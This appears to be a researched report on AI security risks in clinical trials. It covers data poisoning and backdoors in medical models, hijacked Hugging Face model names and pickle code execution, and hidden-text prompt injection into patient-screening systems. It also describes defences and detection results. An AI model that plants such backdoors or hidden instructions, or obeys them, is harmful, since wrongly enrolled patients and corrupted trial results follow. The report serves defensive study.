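A set of 250 poisoned records is 2.5% of a company dataset of 10,000 records and 0.025% of a dataset of 1,000,000. If an attack needed a 2.5% share, an attacker would have to plant 25,000 records in the larger dataset, so collecting more data would itself be a defence. If about 250 records are enough at either size, collecting more data doesn't make the attack any harder, and the defender has to find the same 250 records among a hundred times as many.

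Getting that many items into a public dataset does not seem hard. An earlier study, cited by Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) in *SAGE*, showed that someone could have controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned web images in LAION-400M (0.01%) by buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to.

Later experiments had more mixed results, but they still don't show that diluting poisoned data with clean data is a reliable defence. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the success of a different attack did depend on the poisoned share of the data, but that the attack survived all 11 data-level defences tested. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 poisoned examples to make it answer in German whenever a certain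 name appeared, but the backdoor did not work at all. After they added 100,000 clean examples, it worked 72% of the time. In a small image classifier, adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model trained only on examples containing both the ordinary task and the trigger cannot learn which of them goes with the odd behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger teach the model to link the behaviour to the trigger. A defender who trains a test model only on a suspicious batch may therefore find nothing, even though the same batch would do harm in the full dataset.

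The three studies may disagree about the effect of clean data because they used different attacks. None gives a number that a sponsor could apply to its own records, but they do show that a dataset's size is a poor reason to feel safe.

### From web text to trial data

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to hospitals. It concludes from 41 security studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health-care model regardless of the size of its training set, typically with a success rate of 60% or more. In its opening example, a radiology model misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients because an insider added 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million. The paper also describes eight attacks in more detail, including one in which a dishonest partner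 in a federated project makes a shared pathology model misclassify a rare cancer.

All eight are hypothetical, as the researchers say. They rate their confidence as medium in five and low in three. The times to detection, often 6 to 12 months and sometimes years, are also estimates. The general claim that dataset size does not matter has less support for images than for text, because the experiment by Souly and colleagues used only language models.

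There is better evidence that a few poisoned medical images can be enough when the dataset is small. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, took a public training set of 4,708 chest X-rays, added a small white square to 1% of them (about 47 images), and changed their labels from pneumonia to normal. When new pneumonia X-rays carried the square, the trained model classified 98.9% of them as normal. On X-rays without the square, it was as accurate as a model trained on clean data. The images were only 28 pixels across and the square was plainly visible, so the test was very different from an attack on digital biopsy slides.

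Trial datasets are closer in size to Tamang's than to the web. AIM-NASH, the biopsy-scoring tool, was trained on a little over 5,000 biopsies. If 250 poisoned slides were added to 5,000 clean ones, they would make up nearly 5% of the total, and a reviewer who checked 100 slides at random could expect to see about five of them. If the same 250 were in a dataset of a million, the reviewer would almost certainly see none. Trial staff also know where each record came from, inspectors can ask to see the original, and a stranger on the internet has no way to add records.

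The same features help an insider poison the data. In a small dataset, each record has more influence on the model, and one busy site may supply a large part of a rare group of patients. Honest sites differ in their equipment, staff and patients, so odd data from one site may look like normal variation. Abtahi and colleagues consider pathology staff and research coordinators, who enter data as part of their jobs, among the people best placed to poison medical data. An audit may not catch them, because it compares the trial database with the site's own records, which will match if the same person invented both.

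Human reviewers can also miss poisoned images. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected images poisoned by 16 attacks. When the attacker had altered the images subtly and left the labels correct, the annotators missed more than 86% of them.

### How invented patients could reach a model

The following hypothetical route requires no skill in machine learning. A coordinator at a trial site, who has no interest in AI, invents some patients because the sponsor pays for each one enrolled. To avoid questions, the coordinator records that these patients attend every visit, take every dose and report only mild side effects. The sponsor's automatic checks for impossible values and missing fields find neither. A monitor visits the site and finds that the database matches the paper records.

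Two years after the trial ends, the sponsor's data scientists combine its records with those of other trials to train a model that predicts which patients will drop out. Before they receive the data, a colleague removes the names of patients and sites to protect privacy, so the invented patients look like any other rows in the table. From these rows, the model learns that people with a certain combination of age, diagnosis and medical history are unusually likely to stay in a trial, and the sponsor uses its predictions to decide whom to recruit for the next one.

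If the site invented 40 patients with ten visits each, it contributed 400 rows. That is more than the 250 in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, but the comparison proves little, because visits by the same patient resemble each other and the experiment used a deliberate, consistent trigger. Careless fraud is more likely to degrade the model somewhat than to create a backdoor. An attacker who knew that a model would later be trained on the data could submit fabricated records containing a consistent pattern, and those records would go through the same checks.

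Fraudulent data from a trial site is harder to detect and trace once the company removes the site's identity. If the data scientists keep a coded site number, they can retrain the model leaving out one site at a time and check whether any site changes the predictions more than its size would suggest. If an inspector exposes the fraud years later, the sponsor can also use the code to look up which models were trained on that site's records. However, Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law can make poisoning harder to detect by restricting comparison of records across patients and institutions.

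Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models side by side and having people review the cases on which the models disagree. A radiology model would run alongside its own earlier versions and products from other vendors. Poison that affected only one model would then show up as a disagreement. The idea is reasonable, but they mark it as unvalidated and have not worked out what it would cost. It also depends on the models having learned from different data, because models trained on the same invented patients would agree on the same wrong answers.

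### Models that arrive already tampered with

Few drug companies train a large language model from scratch, because it is expensive. Goh and colleagues note that developers usually adapt an open model instead, and privacy rules give health organisations another reason to do so, because they can run an open model on their own computers. Much of what they use comes from Hugging Face, the public hub where Novo Nordisk had its account. A downloaded model can cause harm in two ways.

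The simpler threat is ordinary malicious software. Many older model files use *pickle*, a format of the Python programming language that can store instructions as well as numbers. Opening such a file runs the instructions, so an attacker can take over the computer before anyone uses the model.

A downloaded model's weights can also contain a backdoor or false information. A virus scanner won't detect either, because the file contains only numbers. Goh and colleagues describe techniques for editing particular facts in a finished model without changing its benchmark scores. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* covers another danger, the malicious fine-tuning of medical models. If a company adapts a tampered model to its own work, the fault may remain. Goh and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which backdoors survived the three main methods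 developers use to make models safe.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a way for an attacker to get a company to download an altered model without persuading anyone to do so. Hugging Face identifies a model by the author's name and the model's name, in the form Author/ModelName, and many programs fetch models by that identifier alone. When an author deletes an account, anyone can register the author's name and upload a different model under the old identifier.

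In the simplest case, downloads fail for a while after the deletion, so users may notice that something has changed. They get no such warning if the author first transferred the model to a new owner, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one and programs that use the old name keep working. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirection stops and those programs fetch the stranger's model. This could easily happen after one company buys another, moves the models to its own account and closes the old account. Such purchases are common in biotechnology.

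Unit 42 tried the method on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two commercial services that offer models from Hugging Face. In each case, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model with hidden code and deployed it through the service. The code ran and gave them access to the computing environment that hosted the model. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited access. On Azure AI Foundry, they obtained the endpoint's permissions, which an attacker could use as an initial way into a customer's cloud account. The researchers removed the code afterwards. Google has scanned for abandoned models every day since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, but the researchers found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names anyone could register.

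These were demonstrations by researchers, not attacks by criminals, but they undermine the common assumption among buyers that a model is safe because it comes from a large cloud provider's catalogue. Even if the provider checked the original model, the customer may receive the replacement.

### Checking where files and data came from

Unit 42 recommends that developers *pin* each model, which means requesting an exact version by its identifier instead of whatever the name currently points to. If a stranger takes over the name, the pinned version will no longer exist there, so the download will fail instead of fetching the stranger's model. For important systems, Unit 42 advises keeping a scanned copy in the company's own storage. It also suggests searching all code for references to outside models, including the comments and default settings, where people forget to look.

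The company can record a cryptographic hash of its copy, as described for the Novo Nordisk breach, and check it each time the model loads. A *digital signature* also proves who approved the file, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Both methods reveal any later change to the file, but they don't show whether the model was sound when it was hashed or signed. A backdoored model that someone signed in good faith will still pass every hash and signature check.

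Safe file formats protect against hidden code. The best known, *safetensors*, stores a model's numbers and their labels but no instructions. A company that accepts only this format removes most of the danger from pickle, as long as it also refuses to run any separate program files that come with the model. The format doesn't protect against backdoored weights, because they are valid numbers and load normally.

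A *provenance record* lists where the data and the base model came from and what anyone did to them. Goh and colleagues want developers to document the source systems and dates of any patient notes they use, and compare this with drug manufacturers' duty to disclose the origin and handling of their ingredients. But manufacturers also test ingredients chemically, and a provenance record is no substitute for testing the data or the model. The record for the invented patients would correctly list a real site in an approved trial as their source. The record is useful later, when the company needs to identify which models to withdraw.

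### Looking for poison in the data

*Outlier screening* is the obvious first test. A program flags records that differ from the rest, such as duplicate images, measurements that vary too little or a site where no participant misses a visit. It works well against careless fraud but badly against an attacker who makes the poisoned records look typical.

Two older methods look inside the trained model instead. When a model processes an image, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. Two images with the same label may have quite different activations if the model recognised one from the shape of the lungs and the other from a white square in the corner.

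The *spectral signature* method takes all the training images with one label and subtracts the average activations from each. It then finds the direction *v* in which the results vary most. Each image gets the score

*s* = ((*a* − *ā*) · *v*)²

where *a* stands for its activations and *ā* for the average. Poisoned images should lie far out along that direction and get high scores. *Activation clustering* instead divides the images with one label into the two groups that fit the activations best. If one group is much smaller than the other, the method flags it as poisoned. Tamang set the limit at 35% of the images with that label, because the program always produces two groups, even from clean data.

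Tamang tested both methods on the chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of everyday photographs, and ran each setting five times. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Images | Share poisoned | Backdoor success | Poison caught by clustering | Spectral ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
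| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 0.0% | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, clustering caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and raised no false alarms on clean data. On the photographs with 10% poisoning, both methods failed completely, although the backdoor worked almost every time. Combining their scores did not help because neither score contained a useful signal.

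The 35% limit probably explains why clustering failed. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images for each label, and Tamang's attack added 5,000 poisoned ones to a single label, so half the images with that label were poisoned and neither group counted as a small minority. For the X-rays, the poisoned share was 28%. Tamang could not confirm this explanation and has no explanation for why the spectral method failed. In two of five runs, clustering also wrongly flagged at least 3% of the clean photographs (about 1,500 images), for no known reason.

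This matters for trials because some of their categories are very small. A set of biopsies might have only 400 slides showing the most severe scarring. If an attacker added 250 poisoned slides with that label, they would make up 38% of the category, and a clustering program with a 35% limit could ignore them. The same 250 slides would stand out in a category of 5,000. A company that uses the method should set the limit separately for each category and be suspicious of a clean result in a small one.

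Tamang's poisoned images also had wrong labels, which a pathologist might notice. Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, is designed for attacks that leave the labels correct and change the images very slightly. It compares each training image with a small set that experts have already confirmed as clean or poisoned, and flags those that most resemble the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, in attacks that need no trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. Because SAGE needs a few confirmed poisoned examples, it suits a company that already knows its data is poisoned and needs to find the remaining poisoned images. Han and colleagues tested it on everyday images, so its performance on medical ones is unknown.

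Defences for text have been less successful. *SCOUT* (2025) compares several on small language models with medical tasks. In a test on therapy and diagnosis, its new method cut the success rate of one attack from 95–100% to 25–44%, depending on the model. In a medical chatbot test, the backdoor still worked 52% of the time on one of the seven models. Even a 25% success rate is serious if the output goes into a safety report.

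### Retraining from a clean copy

Deleting poisoned records from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from them. The cheapest response is to continue training the model on clean data, but the evidence that this works is discouraging. Souly and colleagues found that it weakened their language-switching backdoor only slowly. Tian and Rizoiu found that training on the true capitals restored the correct answers but not the decisions that depended on them. Given the results of Clarke and colleagues, developers also cannot assume that training on more clean data is harmless.

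It is safer to restore copies of the base model and the data from before the poisoning, remove the suspect records and retrain. This works only if the company kept such copies, stored their hashes elsewhere and knows roughly when the poisoning began. If the invented patients entered the database in the first month of a trial, every later backup contains them. If the problem is in a downloaded base model, the company usually lacks the data to rebuild it and has to switch to a different one.

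The company then has to validate the new model under GxP rules and recheck the results the old one produced. If the old model scored biopsies, the company has to run the stored slides through the new model and compare the old and new scores for each patient to find out whether the trial's result changes.

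## Hidden instructions in the records that AI reads to select trial patients

An attacker who cannot access a model's training data or files may still be able to add text to the documents it reads. A model that selects patients for a trial reads medical records, which many people contribute to. Experiments have shown that planted text can change what a model concludes from a hospital letter. No confirmed case from a clinical trial has become public, although job applicants already hide text in their CVs to influence the models that screen them.

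### How a language model screens patients

A trial's protocol lists inclusion criteria, which a participant must meet, and exclusion criteria, any one of which rules a person out. The facts needed to check these criteria are scattered through years of patient notes. According to *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025), most systems collect the patient and trial data, clean them, retrieve the relevant parts of the record and then match the patient to the trial. *Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called RECTIFIER, which fetches the passages closest in meaning to a criterion and asks a language model whether the patient meets it. In a test on a single trial, RECTIFIER was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for trained staff without a medical licence. In a typical recruitment process, an expert reviews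 the selected patients before anyone contacts them.

Kern, in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (2026), describes a smaller system for phase 1 cancer trials, the early trials that look for a safe dose. It works in five steps:

1. A file of patient summaries arrives by e-mail.
2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads each summary and extracts seven facts: the diagnosis, the patient's age, a grade for how active the patient is, and four blood results.
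3. Ordinary software compares the facts with fixed limits, such as an age of 18 to 80, and sorts the patients into eligible, not eligible and ambiguous.
4. For ambiguous cases, the system e-mails the investigator, the doctor in charge of the trial at that site. The model extracts any new facts from the reply, and the software sorts the patient again.
5. The investigator reviews and approves the lists.

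TrialTriage sorted all 90 test cases correctly, but language models had generated those cases from the same seven criteria that the software applies. Kern did not test an attack.

Outside text enters TrialTriage through the e-mailed file and the investigator's reply. The file is the easier target because a summary may repeat what a referral letter, another hospital or the patient said. A system like RECTIFIER searches the whole record, so it takes in far more outside text. Systems that choose among many trials also read the trial descriptions that investigators submit to public registries. An investigator short of patients could plant text there to get the trial recommended more often.

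### Why a model follows text in a record

Before a screening system calls the model, it joins the developer's instructions, the trial's criteria and the patient's notes into one long text. The model splits this text into tokens and predicts what comes next, and any earlier token can influence the prediction, whoever wrote it. Developers put markers around the notes and train the model to treat whatever is inside them as material to analyse. This makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but nothing in the software prevents the model from following one. By contrast, a well-built database stores a command typed into the patient-name field as an odd name and never runs it.

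Medical notes are especially hard to filter for hidden instructions because they are full of genuine ones, such as to stop a drug, repeat a scan or refer the patient to a heart specialist. A filter that removed every instruction would also remove much of the clinical information.

In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a trial coordinator who tells the screening tool to overlook a failed criterion. In *indirect* injection, the attacker plants text in a document that the system reads, and the user may not know it is there. The attacker can make the text invisible to people, such as by matching its colour to the page, or put it inside an image, as *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* describes. Goh and colleagues suggest that planted text could enter hospitals through imported clinical notes.

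The planted text can mislead the model without containing an instruction, for example by falsely stating that a heart scan was normal. People who hide text seem to prefer adding data to giving instructions. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs collected by the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1% contained text hidden from human readers, and in more than 90% of those, the hidden text was only extra data, such as a list of skills.

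Trial sites and patients may have a stronger motive to hide instructions than job applicants do. But unlike applicants, who write their own CVs, patients rarely write their own notes, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to how common hidden instructions would be in trials.

### Experiments on medical models

The best-known result comes from Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a chatbot for advice, and ran each one on three small commercial models, three times with an attack and three times without, for a total of 216 dialogues. In each attack, a program secretly added text to the patient's third message. Some of the text used details of the case to make a bad treatment seem reasonable, and some cited invented studies or guidelines.

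The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 dialogues without an attack. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended it in every attacked dialogue, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36. Two turns later, the unsafe recommendation persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues. The breakdown by severity is less reliable than the total because the paper lists five scenarios as extremely harmful, which would make 45 attacked dialogues, but reports results for 36.

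The team then tried one scenario, thalidomide for a pregnant woman, five times on each of three stronger models. The attack worked all five times on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four times on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so few runs, even five successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 48%. The team also assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser could rewrite messages before they reached the model. Someone who can only plant a sentence in a referral letter has much less control.

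*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compares attacks in which the malicious text is in the user's question with attacks in which it is in a document the system has retrieved. Most of the benchmark's 9,697 items are harmless or borderline questions, and only 1,226 are attacks. Another language model graded each answer for harm from 0 to 4. The researchers call the share of answers graded 2 or higher "attack success" and the share graded 3 or higher "clinical harm". Both rates are based on the harm grade, so neither separately measures whether a model obeyed the attacker.

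Without defences, attacks in the question produced seriously harmful answers (grade 3 or higher) in 64.2% to 98.5% of cases, depending on which of 13 models answered. For attacks in a retrieved document, the range was 1.6% to 64.1%. Qwen-2.5-32B gave an answer graded 2 or higher in 59.4% of the document attacks but a seriously harmful one in only 1.6%. That low rate is little reassurance to a sponsor, because the grades measure harm to a patient who follows the advice. A wrong answer about eligibility might get a low grade and still put the wrong person in a trial.

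The absolute rates are also rough. The grading model produced an unusable grade for more than a quarter of the attacks, and the researchers counted all of those attacks as harmful. Their tests also began after the system had retrieved the malicious document, so the rates don't account for the chance that the system would fail to retrieve it.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) used real hospital notes but put the malicious text in the system's instructions, which the operator normally writes. The researchers gave models summaries of 200 discharge notes and asked about vaccination, drugs and diagnostic tests. The table shows how often three models made a given recommendation with normal and with malicious instructions.

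| Model | COVID-19 vaccine, normal | COVID-19 vaccine, attacked | Dangerous drug pair, normal | Dangerous drug pair, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 86.0% |

The team also fine-tuned models on poisoned answers, which had similar effects. GPT-4o then recommended the dangerous pair 60.2% of the time under normal instructions, yet scored about as well on three medical benchmarks as a version trained on clean answers. These attacks needed far more poisoned data than the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. For some tasks, the effect kept growing until about three-quarters of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. One likely reason is that the model had to change its answers for every patient, whereas a backdoored model only has to respond to a trigger.

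A reviewer in Nature Communications' *Peer Review File* doubted that adding contradictory instructions to a prompt was an attack at all, and later called the setting "somewhat artificial". The researchers replied that people who use a ready-made medical application usually cannot see its instructions. Both have a point, because the experiment shows little about planted letters but fairly models a dishonest vendor or an intruder who edits a screening system's prompt.

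The closest match to a planted letter is a November 2026 experiment by Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, reported in *What the model knows but does not say*. They hid text in the middle of hospital discharge letters and asked Gemma-3-27B to summarise them. One version of the hidden text made the model leave out illnesses. In the published example, the summary of the clean letter mentions a kidney cancer, while the summary of the altered letter contains only general reassurance. Two physicians who read a sample of the summaries without the letters flagged almost none of the omissions.

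A second version of the text promoted nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. Gemma recommended the drug for either 35 or all 50 of the letters, depending on how the researchers disguised the text, and never recommended it for clean letters.

None of these experiments used the strongest models on sale in late 2026, and none attacked a trial-matching system. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) comes closest, with a test in which a model rewrote patient profiles to hide or weaken some facts. The test examined how a system copes with poor records and included no planted instructions or false facts. How often an attack would succeed against a working screening system is therefore unknown.

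### What the wrong patients do to a trial

Suppose a drug improves the endpoint by an average of Δ in patients who can respond to it, and that a fraction *f* of the participants cannot respond because they should never have been enrolled. If the trial assigns patients to the drug or the placebo at random, both groups contain about the same fraction of them. They add nothing to the difference between the groups, so the measured effect is

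(1 − *f*) × Δ + *f* × 0 = (1 − *f*)Δ

The number of patients a trial needs in each group is

*n* = 2σ²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / Δ²

where σ is the spread of the outcome among patients, *z*₁ depends on how small a risk of a false positive the sponsor will accept, and *z*₂ on how sure the sponsor wants to be of detecting a real effect. Replacing Δ with (1 − *f*)Δ multiplies *n* by 1/(1 − *f*)². The last column of the table is for a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the effect as planned, at the usual 5% significance level, whose sponsor doesn't know about the problem and adds no patients.

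| Share who cannot respond | Measured effect | Patients needed | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.11 | 87% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.23 | 83% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.56 | 74% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 2.04 | 62% |

If 10% of the enrolled patients were wrongly selected, a trial planned for 600 patients would need about 741. This assumes that the wrongly selected patients do not change the spread of the outcome. If their outcomes vary more than those of the other patients, the trial would need even more patients.

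An attacker would struggle to fill 10% of a trial with wrongly selected patients. In a trial of 600, that means 60 people, more than most sites enrol, so one dishonest site or a few doctored letters would barely change the result. To do serious damage, the attacker would have to plant text that the system reads for every patient, such as the trial's criteria or the system's own instructions.

Many wrongly selected patients would also be screened out before treatment, because TrialTriage does only the first check. Patients who pass it go on to a physical examination, blood tests and scans. Kern cites a study in which 24.6% of phase 1 candidates failed this second stage. It would probably catch a false blood result in a letter, but it might not catch an illness or earlier treatment missing from the records, because staff look those up in the same records.

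Trials set limits on blood results such as creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail, partly to exclude people whose bodies cannot clear the drug. A patient enrolled because of a single false value could build up a toxic level of it. In a phase 1 trial, this may also harm the drug's prospects. In a common design, investigators stop raising the dose if two of up to six patients have a severe reaction, so one wrongly enrolled patient could contribute to the dose being set too low.

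An attack can also keep suitable patients out of a trial. This slows recruitment and, if it affects one group more than others, leaves the sponsor with less evidence about that group. Investigators are less likely to notice, because nobody examines a patient the system has rejected.

### Separating trusted from untrusted text

The simplest defence is to tell the model to put the developer's instructions above anything in the documents. Lee, Jang and Choi tested this on document attacks using medical models. Serious harm fell from 26.6% to 10.9% in MedGemma-27B but rose from 64.1% to 71.9% in MMed-Llama-3-8B. They also had a small language model remove instructions from the documents first, which helped some models but again made MMed-Llama-3-8B worse. They describe these defences as diagnostic tools that are not ready for clinical use. A sponsor would have to test any defence on the exact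 model it plans to use.

Developers can also train a model to ignore planted instructions. In an example from *SecPO* (2026), text added to the description of a tool that the model can use pushes it towards a wrong diagnosis. The model trained with the new method correctly diagnosed haemorrhoids, while one trained with an older defence, Meta-SecAlign, gave the attacker's answer. This single example was chosen to illustrate the difference, so it does not show how often the training fails. Such training also cannot protect against a planted false fact, because the model is supposed to treat the record as true.

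Limiting what the model can do is safer. In TrialTriage, the model passes seven facts to ordinary software, which decides whether the patient is eligible. A planted instruction to declare the patient eligible should therefore have no effect. The system also cannot write to the patient's record. But an attacker can still get the model to report a creatinine of 1.2 when the letter gives 2.1, and the software will then correctly apply its limit to the wrong number. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) similarly notes that fixed output formats reduce injection but still leave a model's decisions open to influence.

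Hidden text is easier to deal with than visible text. Zhang and colleagues developed two detectors for CVs. One looks for tiny or camouflaged type and asks a language model whether it looks deliberate. The other compares an image of the page with the text extracted from the file. General-purpose injection detectors did worse because a short planted passage is hard to detect in a long document, and medical records are longer than CVs. TrialTriage accepts Word and Excel files, both of which can hide text through formatting. A sponsor could accept only plain text, so that a reviewer might notice any planted sentence. Neither the detectors nor a plain-text rule would help against a false statement in normal type.

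### Showing the evidence and checking the numbers

A screening system can quote the passage behind each eligibility decision, and a simple program can check that the passage is in the record. The check catches facts that the model made up, and the quote lets a reviewer judge the source. A planted sentence passes the check because it is in the record, but a reviewer may be suspicious of an unsigned line claiming a perfect heart scan.

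Quoting works badly for exclusion criteria. A patient usually passes one by lacking something, such as a history of heart failure, so there may be no passage to quote. Requiring quotes would therefore not catch omissions like those Hauke and colleagues produced. A partial remedy is to search the original record for words related to each exclusion criterion, without using the language model, and show the reviewer every match. Planted text cannot make this search skip a match, though the search will also return many irrelevant passages.

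*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a matching system that lets a reviewer inspect its final decision and run it again. VERDICT relies on language models to extract the evidence, so if planted text corrupts that step, running the decision again gives the same wrong answer.

Rule-based checks are strongest when the numbers bypass the language model. If the software takes creatinine directly from the laboratory's database, nothing written in a letter can change it, and a mismatch between the letter and the database is itself a warning. Laboratory data would cover four of TrialTriage's seven criteria, and age could come from the registration system. The diagnosis and the activity grade depend more on what doctors write. Rules also break easily. Until Kern corrected it, TrialTriage's software accepted only "pancreatic adenocarcinoma"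 and misjudged many patients whose summaries said "pancreatic cancer".

### Human review

Nearly every proposal for AI screening has a person approve the final result. Five experienced reviewers each classified 30 of Kern's cases without AI and averaged 96.7% accuracy. Four of their five mistakes were accepting someone ineligible, and two reviewers accepted the same 83-year-old although the age limit was 80. People therefore make some of the mistakes an attacker would want even when nobody is misleading them.

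It is harder to say whether AI makes reviewers more careless. Hauke and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, warn of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation by default because it is usually right and sounds plausible. Evidence from trial recruitment is more encouraging. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a randomised study in which people working with AI screened cancer patients as accurately as people reading the charts without it, and much faster. It also cites a review of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. But nobody was attacking the AI in the randomised study, so it cannot show whether reviewers would notice planted text.

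Ordinary errors also make an attack harder to notice. According to *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, TrialGPT, the forerunner of the system used by the Illinois tumour board, judged 87.3% of individual criteria correctly. A reviewer who expects about one judgement in eight to be wrong has no reason to suspect an attack when they find another error.

A sponsor can make the review more than a formality. Reviewers could record their own judgement on the key exclusion criteria before they see the system's, and check a random sample of rejected patients as well as the accepted ones. The sponsor could also occasionally add invented records containing planted text and count how many the reviewers catch. These checks take up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

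Hauke and colleagues tested an automatic alternative. One model translates Gemma's activations into ordinary sentences, and another checks those sentences for signs of manipulation. This caught 49 of 50 omission attacks, whereas checking the summaries alone caught 2. It caught only 7 of the 50 best-disguised drug promotion attacks, all of which had worked. The method also needs access to the activations, so it suits open models that a company runs itself, not those it rents through a vendor's service.

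If an attack gets past all of these checks, the sponsor will need to find out which patients it affected. To do that, the sponsor needs a record of the exact text the model read, the instructions it received and the facts it extracted for every patient it screened. The version of the workflow software that Kern used kept its records for up to seven days, so they would be gone by the time someone noticed that a site's patients were responding oddly to the drug. An enterprise version can keep them longer.

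## Manipulated images and the AI that scores trial biopsies

In some trials, an AI model helps measure from images whether the treatment is helping patients. An attacker who could alter those images might change the trial's result without touching the drug, the patients or the model. Researchers have fooled medical image models in experiments, but no attack on a model that scores a trial's endpoint has become public. EMA's published account of AIM-NASH, the tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies, describes how the tool works in enough detail to show what such an attack could affect.

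### What AIM-NASH measures

A laboratory prepares two slides from each biopsy. The tool grades the first, which is stained to show cells, for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3) and ballooned cells (0 to 2). The activity score is the sum of these grades. The tool uses the second slide, which is stained to show scar tissue, to assign a fibrosis stage from 0 (no scarring) to 4 (cirrhosis). MASH trials commonly admit patients with an activity score of at least 4. One common endpoint is an improvement of at least one fibrosis stage without a worse activity score, so a difference of one point can decide whether a patient counts as a responder.

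A technician scans the slides, and the laboratory uploads the images to a cloud platform run by PathAI, the Boston company that makes the tool. Convolutional neural networks, which examine an image in small patches, label each pixel as fat, scar tissue and so on. Graph neural networks then turn the labels into scores, taking into account how the labelled areas are arranged.

The pathologist checks the quality of the sample, looks for signs of other diseases and reviews the scores. If the pathologist's reading is within one point of the tool's, the tool's score stands and the pathologist signs off the case. If they differ by two points, the slide goes to a second pathologist, and if the two pathologists cannot agree, the first pathologist's score is final. In the main validation study, pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by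 two points in less than 2%.

This rule stops one pathologist's habits from swaying the scores, but it also helps an attacker. An attack that changed a fibrosis stage by one could get a non-responder counted as a responder while staying within the range pathologists accept.

### Validation and current status

PathAI tested the tool on about 1,500 biopsies from three completed trials. Two expert pathologists supplied the reference scores, with a third to break ties. The table gives the *weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

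| Feature | Pathologist with the tool | Pathologist alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 |
| Ballooned cells | 0.563 | 0.414 |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 |

The tool clearly helped with scoring inflammation and ballooning, on which pathologists agree least, but made almost no difference to scoring fat and fibrosis. It also gave the same scores every time when PathAI ran it five times on the same images. When technicians rescanned the same slides on one scanner on different days, 93% to 96% of the scores matched, and 85% to 91% matched when they used scanners at three different sites.

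EMA also considered results from finished trials that the tool rescored without a pathologist. In FALCON 1, a phase 2 trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the difference between drug and placebo was statistically significant by the tool's scores but not by the human readers'. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, both methods found a significant effect, but the tool found that activity scores fell by at least two points in 41% of treated patients, compared with 56% for the trial's central reader. EMA saw no systematic bias because the changes went in both directions across the trials, but FALCON 1 shows that a trial's result can depend on how the slides are scored.

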